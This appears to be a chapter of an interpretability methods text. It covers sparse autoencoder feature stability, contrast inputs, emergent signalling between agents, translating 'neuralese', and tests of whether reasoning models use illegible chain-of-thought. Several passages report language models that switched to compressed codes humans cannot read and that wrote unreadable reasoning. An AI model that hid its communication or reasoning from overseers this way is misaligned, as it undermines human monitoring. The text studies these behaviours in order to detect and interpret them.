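*Mapping LLM attractor states*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies all these steps to a real model. The study is informal and the model's outputs were readable, so it is useful here mainly for its method. It investigates whether a language model has "attractors", regions of its output that its responses tend to settle into.

The author gave DeepSeek V3 each of the 1,000 longest conversations from LMSYS, a dataset of chats between people and language models, and then asked it to "deeply feel into" whichever part of the conversation was "most alive right now", in words or sounds. An OpenAI embedding model converted the answers into vectors, and UMAP reduced these to 50 dimensions. Four methods of choosing the number of clusters, including the silhouette score, all gave five. The post presents this agreement as a sign that the clusters are real, but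 it is weaker evidence than it seems because all four methods used the same compressed vectors, so any gaps that UMAP exaggerated would have affected all of them.

The author next tested whether the conversation predicted the cluster. The same OpenAI model embedded the conversations, and a simple statistical classifier learned from 500 of them to predict which cluster the answer would fall into, then made predictions for the other 500. Over 20 random splits, the average kappa was 0.505. Kappa is another score that corrects for chance:

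κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If the five clusters were the same size, guessing would be right 20% of the time, and a kappa of 0.505 would mean that about 60% of predictions were correct.

So the clusters do depend on the conversations, but perhaps only on shallow features of them. About a fifth of the conversations bordered on the pornographic, and the author connects these with a cluster labelled "sensual / embodied". Another cluster was labelled "non-english", and the author confirmed that it covered answers in other languages. A model that answers in the language of the conversation, and in roughly its tone, would give a respectable kappa even if it had no lasting states for its answers to express. The post describes only one answer per conversation, so we can't tell whether the same conversation would lead to the same cluster again.

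A commenter raised a different problem, that the question itself strongly affects the answers. Every answer replied to an unusual request for a report of feelings, and the clusters may reflect how DeepSeek V3 handles that request after different kinds of conversation. The commenter proposed repeating the experiment with a very different question, such as asking the model to describe its current processing state. If the clusters disappeared, the author would have mapped the effect of combining a conversation with the original request, and not anything more general about the model. The author welcomed the suggestion, but the post doesn't report testing it. Varying the instruction in repeated trials guards against the same problem.

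In a more controlled study, *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026), seven language models debated 20 controversial topics in pairs. When a model debated a copy of itself, the conversations moved towards stable regions that were specific to the model rather than the topic. A string that recurred for this reason would be much better evidence of which model produced it than of what the conversation was about.

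### Sparse autoencoders

The same problem is harder for internal states. An activation pattern hardly ever recurs exactly. Assigning each pattern to only one cluster would also lose too much information, because a model processing a sentence about a bridge in winter may need to track the bridge, the season and the grammar at once. Individual neurons don't provide ready-made categories either, since many respond to several unrelated things.

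The most popular tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small neural network that researchers train on another model's activations. Its encoder turns an activation vector x into a much longer list of numbers z₁, z₂, …, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder has a fixed direction dⱼ for each position in the list and rebuilds the original as a weighted sum:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

Training adjusts both parts to make the rebuilt vector as close as possible to the original. Researchers call each position, together with its direction, a feature, which here means something inside the network. For example, the SAE in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) describes 512 activations of a small language model with a dictionary of 8,192 features, at most 64 of which can be active at a time. An SAE with a fixed limit of this kind,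 k, is called a TopK SAE.

An SAE can assign dozens of active features to one activation pattern, whereas k-means assigns the pattern to a single cluster. Like k-means, an SAE always returns an answer. It produces as many features as the researcher asked for, and people can usually come up with names for many of them.

### Whether features recur across seeds

An SAE starts training from random weights. If its features reflect structure in the model's activations, a second SAE trained with a different seed should learn them too. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by pairing each feature in one SAE with a feature in another to maximize the average cosine similarity. They did this separately for the encoder and the decoder, and counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a similarity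 of at least 0.7. The share was 42% for Pythia 160M, a small language model, and 30% for the much larger Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of about 131,000 features.

The features that did not recur were often easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, while its closest partner in the other SAE responded to small groups of letters inside longer words. Even across nine SAEs of the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in any one SAE appeared in none of the others. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE usefully divides up a model's activations but does not list the features the model really uses.

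The seeds have to be different. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that all the SAEs in its public Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed, and they suspect this is why another group was able to match features between those SAEs.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, are more hopeful. They report a consistency of 0.80 between TopK SAEs with different seeds, but this is the average similarity of the matched pairs, so we can't compare it directly with a share of features. If half the pairs had a similarity of 0.95 and half had 0.65, the average would be 0.80, although only half would pass the 0.7 threshold. They also argue that TopK designs produce more consistent features, but Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with an older design that penalises activity instead of capping it.

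Some of this disagreement may come from a trade-off between stable features and accurate reconstruction. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) compared the designs on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and counted a feature as stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs. With about the same number of features active at once, 81% of features were stable in the older design and 52% in TopK. But the older design reproduced less of the variation in the activations, 83% against 89% for TopK.

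The main experiment used 96 SAEs to estimate how often each feature reappears across them. Most features reappeared either nearly always or almost never. About 10% were unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5% of the other SAEs. Removing unstable features did little damage to the rebuilt activations or to GPT-2's predictions, while removing far fewer stable features did a lot. Unstable features also tended to respond to spelling and punctuation, whereas stable ones more often responded to phrases or broader groups of meanings.

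Although the individual unstable features differed between SAEs, together they occupied much the same region of the activation space in every SAE, so they were not just noise. Gerasimov and colleagues compare this to choosing axes. On a flat surface, north and east will locate any point, but so will north-east and south-east, and nothing about the surface favours either pair. They built artificial data with 80 independent features and 20 more that all lay in a single plane. SAEs trained on this data recovered the 80 almost every time, but the 20 only about a quarter of the time. The researchers don't claim that this explains every unstable feature in a real model. Where it does, the candidate for the vehicle is the whole plane, and a researcher who ascribes content to one direction within it is ascribing it to something that the next SAE will probably not contain.

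Recurrence also depends heavily on settings. Lim and colleagues trained SAEs from three seeds on Pythia-70m and found that 64% of the features were stable with 64 active at a time, 56% with 128, and only 3% with 256. With 256 active, most features had almost stopped responding to anything, but only about 16% of those still in use were stable. At the two lower settings, the activity of features matched by direction had a median correlation of 0.90 on the same text, so the matches were more than geometrical coincidences.

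The features an SAE finds also depend on the amount of training data, and the usual quality scores don't reveal how much. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For one design, increasing the sample from 5 million to 50 million tokens raised the share of closely matched features from 2% to 29%. The SAEs trained on small samples reconstructed the activations nearly as well as the reference did, but with mostly different features.

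### Features in random networks

A harder test is to look for features where there should be none. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models whose weights were random numbers. They judged the features with a common automatic procedure, in which one language model describes a feature from examples of text that activate it, and a model then uses the description to tell correctly marked examples from incorrectly marked ones. The more accurately it does this, the more interpretable the feature is rated.

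In many settings, features from the random networks scored about as well as features from trained ones, especially when the networks were large. Scores dropped to around chance only in a control where each occurrence of a word entered the network as fresh random noise. This suggests that an SAE can pick up a regularity that exists without any learning, since a random network still turns the same word into similar activations each time. Those activations are much like the checksum, which depends reliably on a photograph without being about it. The random networks' features tended to respond to just one or a few words, while those of trained networks became less tied to particular words in later layers. Heap and colleagues say that SAEs may capture far more from trained networks than from random ones, but that the average score doesn't show it.

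Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised part of the SAE instead. They held that part at or near its random values and trained the rest. The best of these partly random SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs, and did about as well when the researchers used features to edit the model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72). In artificial data with 3,200 known features, three of four SAE designs found only 7–9% of the features while reproducing about 71% of the variation in the data.

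Learned features do outperform random ones on some tasks. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) compared an SAE with a random dictionary of the same size and similar sparsity, and the SAE was clearly better at several matching tasks, including biomedical ones. A researcher still has to run a random baseline to find out whether learned features beat it on a given task.

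Recurrence across seeds distinguishes trained networks from random ones better than interpretability scores do. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, the stable features largely disappeared, although SAEs trained on that network could still get high interpretability scores. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, recommends that researchers report how many features recur whenever they report how well an SAE reconstructs the activations.

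## Which feature of the input the output tracks

An output that reliably goes with certain inputs may depend on anything those inputs have in common. Suppose "vornek" has passed the repeated trials and appears for nearly every photograph of a bridge. All the bridges in the set have grey stone arches. Their photographs came from a different website than the others and have larger files, which usually means finer detail. The researcher also named the subject of each photograph in the prompt, so the word "bridge" accompanies every picture of one. "Vornek" could be tracking bridges, grey arches, fine detail or a word in the prompt. More runs with the same inputs won't show which, because the four always occur together.

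### Contrast inputs

The remedy is to make copies of an input that each differ from it in one feature, and to repeat the trials on every copy. Such copies are contrast inputs. These are invented results for one photograph, with 25 runs per version:

| Version | Runs with "vornek" |
|---|---|
| Original: grey arched bridge, large file, "bridge" in the prompt | 24 |
| "Bridge" changed to "place" in the prompt | 23 |
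| File compressed to a fifth of its size | 24 |
| Stone recoloured red | 22 |
| Arches replaced with a flat deck on thin posts | 9 |
| Road removed, arches left standing as a ruin | 21 |

Chance could easily produce a drop of one, two or three, but it would produce a drop from 24 to 9 only about once in 100,000 experiments. So for this photograph, the word tracks the arches more closely than the bridge. But the flat bridge still produced "vornek" in 36% of runs, compared with 5% for the harbours in the original example, so features other than arches may also matter.

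The 25 runs show how the model responds to one photograph, but a claim about bridges in general requires many bridges. If the researcher repeats the whole table with 20 bridges, the sample size for that claim is 20 bridges, not 500 runs. Editing also leaves traces, such as a blurred patch where the arches used to be, and the model might respond to those. As a control, the researcher can use the same editing tool on something irrelevant, such as a cloud, and check that the model still outputs "vornek".

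Changing one feature at a time can also miss combinations. For example, colour might make no difference when the bridge has arches, while a flat grey bridge gets "vornek" and a flat red one doesn't. To find this out, the researcher has to test every combination of features. With four features and two settings each, that means 16 versions and 400 runs per photograph. If "vornek" appears for both bridges and ruined arches, it could mean "bridge or arch", or it could mean "bridge" and sometimes be wrong. Philosophers call this ambiguity the disjunction problem.

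The biggest limitation is that a researcher can vary only the features they have thought of, and a model may use one that nobody would think of.

### Agents that invented signals for pictures

This happened in experiments with referential games, in which two neural networks receive a pair of pictures. The sender also gets an input that identifies the target picture, and it sends a symbol to the receiver, which has to pick the target. The symbols start without meanings, and both networks get a reward when the receiver is right. The design goes back to the signalling games that the philosopher David Lewis used in his theory of convention.

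In 2017, Angeliki Lazaridou and colleagues ran such games with photographs of 463 kinds of thing, including beavers and bayonets. In one version, the two networks saw different photographs of the same kinds of thing, so the sender and receiver might see different beavers. The researchers wanted to force the symbols to stand for concepts, since the networks no longer shared the details of a particular photograph.

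Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, rebuilt both versions and examined how the networks represented the pictures. They measured how similar each pair of pictures was in the sender's activations, in the receiver's activations and in the original image data, then correlated these three sets of similarities. When the networks saw the same photographs and learned to communicate, the sender's similarities had a correlation of 0.98 with the receiver's. Each set had a correlation of only 0.33 with the similarities in the image data, which came from a network trained to recognise these same kinds of thing. Two photographs of avocados had a similarity of 0.82 in the image data but −0.27 in the sender, while a cabin in a field and a telephone had a similarity of 0.02 in the image data but 0.94 in the sender.

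Bouchacourt and Baroni then replaced the image data with random noise, which depicts no objects. The receiver still picked the right target 95% of the time if the networks had trained on shared photographs and 87% if they had trained on different ones, compared with 50% for guessing. So the networks could succeed without concepts, even in the game designed to require them.

In a further test, Bouchacourt and Baroni kept a pair of noise inputs fixed and changed only which one was the target. The sender's most probable symbol changed in more than 99% of pairs, which they took as a sign that the sender compares the two inputs instead of naming the target. This result alone is weaker evidence than it seems, because the main experiments had 100 symbols, and a sender that gave every input its own fixed name would also nearly always change symbol. With only two symbols, though, such a sender would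 give both inputs the same name, and so keep the same symbol, in at least half of all random pairs. Bouchacourt and Baroni report the same patterns with vocabularies from 2 to 1,000 symbols, which supports their interpretation if those patterns include the result of this test. Keeping the target and swapping the other input would be a more direct test, since a sender that names the target should keep its symbol, while one that compares the inputs would often change it.

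The symbols these networks used tracked some low-level relation between two inputs, for which English has no word. Someone who had only seen the networks succeed with photographs would probably have translated one of the symbols as "beaver".

An output can also track something about the network that produces it. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (2019), Lowe, Foerster and colleagues trained pairs of networks on games in which each player sees a table of payoffs, can send a message, and then chooses an action. The messages carried information about the sender's next action, so it looked as if the players were announcing their plans. In the smallest games, the mutual information between message and action was 0.202. Lowe and colleagues then replaced every message with a random one before the other player saw it, throughout training. The mutual information between the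 original messages and the sender's actions was still 0.198, although the other player could not have learned anything from those messages.

Messages correlated with actions because each player used the same layers to choose both, and those layers learned to sort situations by the action to take. Anything computed from them was likely to correlate with the action. The figure was still 0.171 when the part of the network that produced messages received no training, but it dropped to 0.028 when messages and actions came from separate networks.

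Lowe and colleagues use "positive signalling" for a dependence between a player's messages and its own observations or actions, and "positive listening" for an effect of those messages on another player. They found positive signalling without positive listening. In the case of the bridge photographs, the model's own behaviour therefore belongs on the list of things that "vornek" might track. If the model is about to refuse a request or write a long answer, the word might be linked to that behaviour and only indirectly to bridges.

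### Language models that invent signals

More recent experiments use ready-made language models, which learn a code from the record of earlier rounds instead of through training. In *From Signals to Structure*, Talebirad, Redman and colleagues (2026) had two copies of gpt-5.4-mini play a referential game with eight objects, one for each combination of red or blue, circle or square, and small or large. The features were therefore fully crossed from the start. In one set of experiments, the sender wrote three-letter messages using an alphabet of three letters. Talebirad and colleagues calculated the mutual information between each message position and each feature over the last 50 of 200 rounds.

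One letter could track a feature almost perfectly even though the whole message failed to identify the object. When the models could see only their last 20 rounds, the best pairing of letter position and feature averaged 0.94 bits out of a possible 1, though this is the largest of nine values, so luck inflates it a little. Yet 75% of the objects shared their usual message with another object. The receiver was still right 66% of the time, against 25% for guessing, partly because it chose among only four objects and could often rule out the others.

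In each of three runs where the models could also keep private notes, at least one position came to stand for a single feature. The pairing of positions with features varied between runs, so a dictionary made for one run would be wrong for the next. Similarly, the features of one sparse autoencoder may be missing from another.

The signals in *GlossoGen* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026) are closer to unreadable text. Two language models had to treat an alien called a Veyru. One could see the symptoms and act, and the other had the instructions. Every character they exchanged used up time. Under a tight time limit, strong models such as Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.4 moved from English to compressed codes that people could not understand, but only if they could also discuss earlier rounds in a separate channel without the limit. With both the time pressure and the discussions, the messages'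 average perplexity, a measure of how poorly an English language model predicts a text, rose from about 320 to 1,700.

The researchers had built the world that the messages were about. It had 14 possible conditions, each with a treatment template that could specify one of six faces of the cube, one of three intensities and a duration. The researchers could therefore test the code on combinations that had never come up. The models reliably wrote and understood new forms that fitted the code's pattern, which they could not have done if the code were only a list of memorised messages. Few investigators of real outputs have a complete list of what a message could be about, or a record of the models discussing their own conventions.

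### Translation by matching beliefs

Even with a good list of situations, the investigator needs a rule for choosing the English phrase that matches a message. The phrase people use most often in the same situations may be common because it is vague, so Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017) proposed in *Translating Neuralese* that a message and a phrase match when they lead a listener to similar beliefs about the speaker's situation. "Neuralese" was their name for the lists of numbers that cooperating neural networks sent each other.

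Let *a* be the speaker and *b* the listener, and let x_a and x_b be what each of them observes. If the listener reasons by Bayes' rule, then after a message z its belief about the speaker's situation is

β(z, x_b) = p(x_a | z, x_b) = p(z | x_a) p(x_a, x_b) / Σ p(z | x′_a) p(x′_a, x_b),

where the sum runs over every situation x′_a that the speaker could be in. The quality of z′ as a translation of z is then

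q(z, z′) = E[ D_KL( β(z, X_b) ‖ β(z′, X_b) ) | z, z′ ].

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

D_KL(β ‖ β′) = Σ β(x_a) log( β(x_a) / β′(x_a) ).

It is zero when the beliefs are identical and grows as they differ more. The E averages over the contexts in which the messages occur, so a good translation has to work in general. The best translation of z is the z′ with the lowest q.

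Suppose two cars are nearing a junction and can't see each other. One sends a list of numbers, which leaves the other with probabilities of 0.7 that the sender is approaching, 0.2 that it is waiting and 0.1 that it has left. The English phrase "nearly there" would give (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), and "all clear" would give (0.1, 0.2, 0.7). With logarithms to base 2, the distance to "nearly there" is

0.7 log₂(0.7/0.6) + 0.2 log₂(0.2/0.3) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.1) ≈ 0.156 − 0.117 + 0 ≈ 0.04 bits,

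and the distance to "all clear" is

0.7 log₂(0.7/0.1) + 0.2 log₂(0.2/0.2) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.7) ≈ 1.965 + 0 − 0.281 ≈ 1.68 bits.

"Nearly there" is therefore the better translation in this context. The procedure requires only two models and no bilingual texts. One model predicts which messages the network sends in which situations, and the other, fitted to transcripts of human players, predicts which phrases people use.

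Andreas and colleagues considered defining meaning by the listener's actions instead, but rejected this using an example. One language has a name for each of three shapes, while another has only "few" and "many", for the number of sides. A listener must pull a lever according to the shape's size. The hexagon and the only shape with few sides are large, while the other many-sided shape is small. Only translating "hexagon" as "few" guarantees that the listener pulls the right lever, but it gives the listener a false belief about the shape. Matching beliefs gives "many", which is vague but true.

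They also proved that preserving a listener's beliefs limits how much reward it loses by acting on a translation. In a simplified game with rewards between 0 and 1, a listener who chooses the best action given its beliefs loses at most √(2D) in expected reward from a translation with q ≤ D. The formula uses natural logarithms, so D must first be converted from bits. For 0.04 bits, the loss is at most about 0.23. For 1.68 bits, the formula gives 1.53, which guarantees nothing because the loss can't exceed 1 anyway.

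The method worked best in referential games with colours and pictures of birds, where it beat both random translation and always choosing the most likely phrase. For colours, a listener did slightly better with translated messages than with people's own descriptions. A driving game like the example was much harder. Given a translated message, the listener had to choose which of two situations the speaker was in, and it was right 57% of the time for translations into English and 61% for translations into neuralese. Choosing the most likely phrase gave 45% in both directions, worse than the 50% for random translation. Without translation, accuracy was 85% for messages between networks and 77% for human messages. The "human" listener in these tests was a statistical model, whose choices in the driving game matched those of real people 77% of the time. The translations therefore kept some of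 what the messages conveyed about driving but lost most of it.

The criterion also depends on which situations the investigator includes. If every bridge in the collection is a grey arch, "bridge" and "grey arch" induce the same belief about which photograph the model saw, so q gives no basis for choosing between them. Contrast inputs help here too, because they add situations that fit one phrase but not the other.

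### Quine's indeterminacy of translation

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued that some rival translations fit all the same evidence. In *Word and Object* (1960), he imagined a linguist among speakers of an unknown language, with no dictionary or interpreter. A rabbit runs past, someone says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". But wherever there is a rabbit, there are also undetached parts of a rabbit and a brief stage in a rabbit's life. Pointing doesn't help, because pointing at a rabbit also means pointing at a part and a stage. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but would first have to translate "the same as". If that phrase means "belongs to the same animal as", then "rabbit part" fits all the answers just as well.

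*What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (2026) compares the linguist to engineers trying to work out what a machine's terms refer to. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) restates the problem statistically as non-identifiability, where the same observations fit more than one assignment of meanings.

Contrast inputs can separate bridges from arches, grey stone and the word "bridge", because a photograph can have one without the others, but they can't separate bridges from undetached bridge parts, because every photograph of a bridge shows both. Counting doesn't settle the matter either. If the model prints "vornek" once for a bridge with six arches and twice for two bridges, it seems to be counting bridges and not parts, but a follower of Quine could read the repetition as "parts of two separate structures". As with the rabbit, we can keep the odd translation by adjusting another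 one.

Some ambiguities that look like this are easier to resolve. *Successful Misunderstandings* (Kondylidis, Yaman et al., 2025) studied simple learning agents that took turns as sender and receiver. The sender saw a red or green state, and the receiver, in a separate environment, opened or closed a switch. Both learned only whether they had earned the reward. Suppose the right responses are to close the switch for red and open it for green. Agent A sends "x" for red, and B learns to close the switch on "x". When B is the sender, it uses "x" for green, and A learns to open the switch on "x". Every exchange succeeds, but the two agents use "x" in opposite ways. This happened in about 40% of 1,000 runs.

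When a third agent joined the pairs, the groups averaged only 80% of the maximum reward, even after 10,000 more rounds. Groups of three that interacted from the start almost always ended up using the signals in the same way. C has to respond correctly to both A and B, so A and B can't use "x" for different colours. All the evidence from the pair had been compatible with opposite uses of the signals, but adding a partner revealed them. Quine, by contrast, claims that no additional partner or test would settle whether a word refers to rabbits or rabbit parts.

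Quine also held that there is no further fact about which translation is correct, which is a stronger claim than that the linguist lacks evidence. *Concept Alignment* (2024) takes the argument as a reason not to rely on conversation alone when judging whether a person and a model like ChatGPT mean the same thing, and recommends comparing their underlying concepts instead. Researchers can look inside a model, which Quine's linguist could not do with a speaker. But an activation pattern that appears for every bridge also appears for every set of undetached bridge parts, so the same question arises about what the pattern represents.

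The tie matters little for most purposes, because "bridge" and "undetached bridge part" lead to the same predictions about when "vornek" will appear and what a program that reads it will do. The measure q gives them a distance of zero because they are true in the same situations. An investigator can claim that "vornek" tracks the presence of bridges and stop there. Contrast inputs can narrow an ascription to a group of contents that occur together, but choosing "bridge" from the group is partly a matter of convenience.

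### Contents that match no human concept

A model's output might have no translation, rather than too many as in Quine's example. Cappelen and Dever, whose data-mining system found a cause of falling lifespans that fits none of our categories, call this alien content. They consider an objection from followers of Quine and of Donald Davidson, who developed Quine's method, that the method might always produce some translation. They reply that we might see that a system sorts things intelligently and still find that none of our categories sorts them the same way. They add that the method relies on the speaker's beliefs and desires, or at least on rational action, and an AI system may have none of these.

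Translating with the measure q always gives an answer, because it selects the closest phrase available, however far away that is. Getting an answer is therefore no sign that the translation is right. When the three shapes are equally likely, "hexagon" puts all the listener's belief on one shape, while "many" splits it evenly between two. The distance is log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit, but "many" is still the closest phrase in the poorer language. Even the best translation may be wrong, and a low score is reassuring only for the situations that the investigator included.

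Contrast inputs remain useful even when no English word matches the output. Suppose a model outputs "vornek" for photographs of arched bridges, ribcages and some spiral staircases, but not for tunnels or hoops. With enough trials, a researcher could learn to predict which new photographs will produce the word without being able to say what it means. Cappelen and Dever think we might learn some alien categories from examples this way. They suggest two other strategies for cases where we can't translate.

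One approach, called bridging, is to find a content of our own that corresponds to the alien one without being the same. Our content might be similar to the alien one, cover only part of it, as a description of a painting does, or serve a comparable function. For example, "Ouch" expresses pain and "I am in pain" reports it, so neither translates the other, but someone who takes one for the other will usually understand the speaker well enough.

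The other strategy is integration, or adopting the alien content as our own. We could easily introduce the word "gloobish" for whatever feature makes a system's red light flash, but if the word means only that description, using it conveys no more than pointing at the light. The aim is for "gloobish" to mean the feature itself, as the system's own signal does. To achieve this, we would need to know what gives the system's signals their meaning, and the ways people borrow words from experts may not work with a machine.

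In these examples, the output still sorts things into kinds, as our predicates do. Cappelen and Dever also imagine an AI system that draws maps and keeps revising its methods, until its maps mix spatial, temporal and political relations in ways that make them unrecognisable to us as maps. In *Going Whole Hog* (Cappelen and Dever, 2025), they add that tests designed for human minds would be a poor way to measure minds with such contents.

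Eklund's draft response, *AI and Alien Languages*, separates three things that Cappelen and Dever group together. The mildest is an odd predicate, like the philosopher Nelson Goodman's "grue", which applies to things that are green and observed before some future date, or blue and not observed by then. The other two are languages whose sentences have parts unlike names and predicates, and languages that describe the world without sentences that can be true or false. Eklund counts only these two as alien, because "grue" works grammatically just as "green" does. He believes that such languages are possible, mainly because he finds the arguments against them unconvincing. Predicates like "grue" are still a problem for contrast inputs, because no trial run today can show whether "vornek" will switch from bridges to harbours in 2030.

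He also questions whether any supposed example represents anything, because we can easily invent strings and pair them with possible states of the world, and the pairing alone may not be enough. He questions, too, whether any such example is really alien. "Socrates Plato" looks like nonsense, but it would be an ordinary false sentence in a language where putting two names together means that they name the same person. Sentences in perfect English might have an alien structure if the system processes them very differently from the way people do, though Eklund regards this as speculation.

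We can't tell how strange an output's content is from how the output looks, as the experiments with invented signals show. The messages about the Veyru are unreadable, but they concern symptoms and treatments that the researchers could list in English. The symbols in Bouchacourt and Baroni's games looked like names for beavers and bayonets, yet their content was the closest to alien in any of these experiments.

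## Whether the model uses the unreadable text

"Vornek" might track arches perfectly even though no later process, inside the model or outside it, uses the word. It would then be a by-product, like the sound of a car's exhaust. A mechanic can learn a lot about the engine from that sound, but the car doesn't use it. Many of the messages in Lowe and colleagues' games were like this, since they matched the sender's next move even when the other player never received them.

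A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before its final answer. If some of that text is unreadable to us, the model may still use it, because it takes all the text so far as input when it writes each new token. *State over Tokens* (2025) treats the tokens' main role as carrying the state of the computation from one step to the next, since each step starts afresh. The paper therefore recommends interpreting the tokens in that role and setting aside what they mean as English. If this is right, unreadable tokens could carry the state as well as readable ones. But a model can also write tokens that don't affect anything it writes later, and we can't tell whether tokens have an effect just by looking at them.

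### Changing the text before the model answers

The remedy is to intervene on the text. In another invented case, a model writes about 200 unreadable tokens before answering each of 100 arithmetic problems. The researcher changes those tokens before the model answers:

| Text before the answer | Right answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| The model's own unreadable text | 80 |
| No text | 50 |
| The same number of dots | 52 |
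| Unreadable text from another problem | 38 |

The model gets 30 fewer answers right when the text is deleted, but deletion changes three things at once. The model loses whatever information the text contained. It also loses computation, because each token gives it another pass through its layers, which it could use to work on the problem regardless of what the tokens are. And it has to answer in an unfamiliar situation, since it normally writes something first.

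The dots restore the computation that the original tokens allowed. If they had brought the score back to 80, the model would have needed only that computation. Here they barely raise the score, which suggests that the particular tokens matter. This isn't conclusive, because a model that never writes dots may not be able to use them.

Text from another problem has the right style and length, so it is less likely to affect the model merely by being unfamiliar, but it has no connection with the problem at hand. Suppose that 30 of the 62 wrong answers in the last row are the right answers to the problems that the text came from. So many matches are unlikely to be a coincidence, so the text must carry something about the answer, and the model must be acting on it. If the model had done as well with the swapped text as with the original, it would not have been using the text's connection with the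 problem, however strongly the text depended on the input.

The researcher can also give the text to a second model. If that model solves 40 problems without the text and 65 with it, the text contains something useful that isn't specific to the model that wrote it. If the second model still solves only 40 with the text, the result is harder to interpret, because the text may have no content or may be in a code that only the first model can use.

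Finally, the researcher can retrain the model on chains without the unreadable parts, so that it gets used to their absence, but this also changes the model. A return to 80 would show that the model can learn to do without the text, though the original model may still have relied on it.

Another method leaves the chain unedited and has the model finish it many times from just before a given step, then many times from just after it. If the model reaches the right answer in 40 of 100 continuations from the first point and 55 of 100 from the second, the step raised its chance of success by 15 percentage points. The method takes a lot of computation, because even with these 200 continuations the standard error of the difference is about 7 points. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (*Legibility is Not Interpretability*, 2026) used a measure of this kind as the true importance of each step, and found that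 a step's wording only partly reveals its importance.

### Reasoning from the wrong maze

Readable text can also be misleading about whether the model uses it. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small language models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. With mazes, a program can check every step of the reasoning, which is practically impossible for pages of meandering English.

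The reasoning came from A\*, a standard search algorithm. For each cell n that it considers, A\* calculates

f(n) = g(n) + h(n),

where g(n) is the number of moves from the start and h(n) is an estimate of the moves still needed, here the horizontal distance to the goal plus the vertical distance. It keeps exploring from the cell with the lowest total. The researchers had the algorithm print a line whenever it added a cell to its list or finished with one, and these lines made up the "trace". One set of models learned from 500,000 mazes with the correct trace and path for each. Another set learned from the same mazes and paths, but with the traces shuffled, so that each maze came with the record of a search through a different maze. A third learned only from mazes and paths.

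They did this separately for two kinds of maze. Wilson mazes have no loops, while Searchformer-style mazes can have them. The "cave" mazes in the last column were unlike either model's training set:

| Training mazes | Trace in training | Solved, same kind of maze | Solved, caves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | None | 10.0% | 0.1% |
| Wilson | Correct | 79.9% | 0.0% |
| Wilson | Swapped | 83.3% | 11.7% |
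| Searchformer-style | Correct | 56.2% | 62.1% |
| Searchformer-style | Swapped | 89.1% | 95.4% |

The traces helped a great deal, even when they described the wrong maze. The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid search of the maze they were solving. When only some of the traces in a smaller training set were swapped, accuracy first fell, then rose again as the swapped share grew. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that the traces' consistency matters more than their correctness.

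The Searchformer-style model had learned from correct traces, but further training with rewards for correct paths still made its solutions less likely to come with a valid trace. The share of solutions with one fell from 81.1% to 43.4%, while the share of mazes it solved rose from 56.2% to 89.1%. The checker rejects a trace for a single illegal step, so some of the invalid traces may have been mostly right and still useful.

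It would be wrong to read a swapped model's trace as its reasoning about the maze, even though the trace is in perfect A\* notation and comes just before a correct path. But the experiment doesn't show that the models ignore their traces, because the swap took place in training and the models adapted to it. Testing whether a model trained on correct traces uses them would require swapping its traces when it answers, as in the invented case. The main comparison also has no model trained with dots in place of traces, so we can't tell how much of the gain over 10.0% comes from extra computation. And "invalid" means only that a trace breaks the rules of A\*. Such a trace could still vary with the maze in a way the model uses, particularly after training that rewards only the path. Repeated trials on the same mazes could check for this.

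### QwQ without its unreadable reasoning

The best-known test on unreadable chains of thought is in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*. Jose (2025) gave 14 models very difficult science questions from the GPQA-Diamond set. Ten were reasoning models, which developers train by rewarding right answers. Every reasoning model except the six Claude models sometimes wrote illegible chains, then returned to ordinary English for the final answer. DeepSeek-V3, the model from which DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1, almost never wrote illegibly, which suggests that the reward-based training is the cause.

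The chains usually started out readable and deteriorated. On a chemistry question about how many products a reaction could have, R1 began by restating the problem in plain English. By the end it was writing "Olso, Mom likes y'all base abstracts tot tern a and one", and shortly afterward it gave the answer, 2.

To test whether such text is useful, Jose split chains of thought by QwQ, a reasoning model from Alibaba, into chunks of about 5,000 characters. Another language model scored each chunk for illegibility. Jose cut each chain where the scores reached 6, gave QwQ only the part before the cut, and made it answer immediately. Wrong answers increased by 36%. The results were similar with chunks of 500 characters, which allow a more precise cut.

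The abstract of Jose's paper describes the effect as a 53% drop in accuracy, which sounds like a different result. The two figures can describe the same change, because one is relative to the right answers and the other to the wrong ones. If QwQ had gone from 404 right and 596 wrong out of 1,000 to 190 right and 810 wrong, it would have lost 53% of its right answers and given 36% more wrong ones. (These counts are only an illustration. Jose's grading also allowed for partly correct answers, which would alter the sum.)

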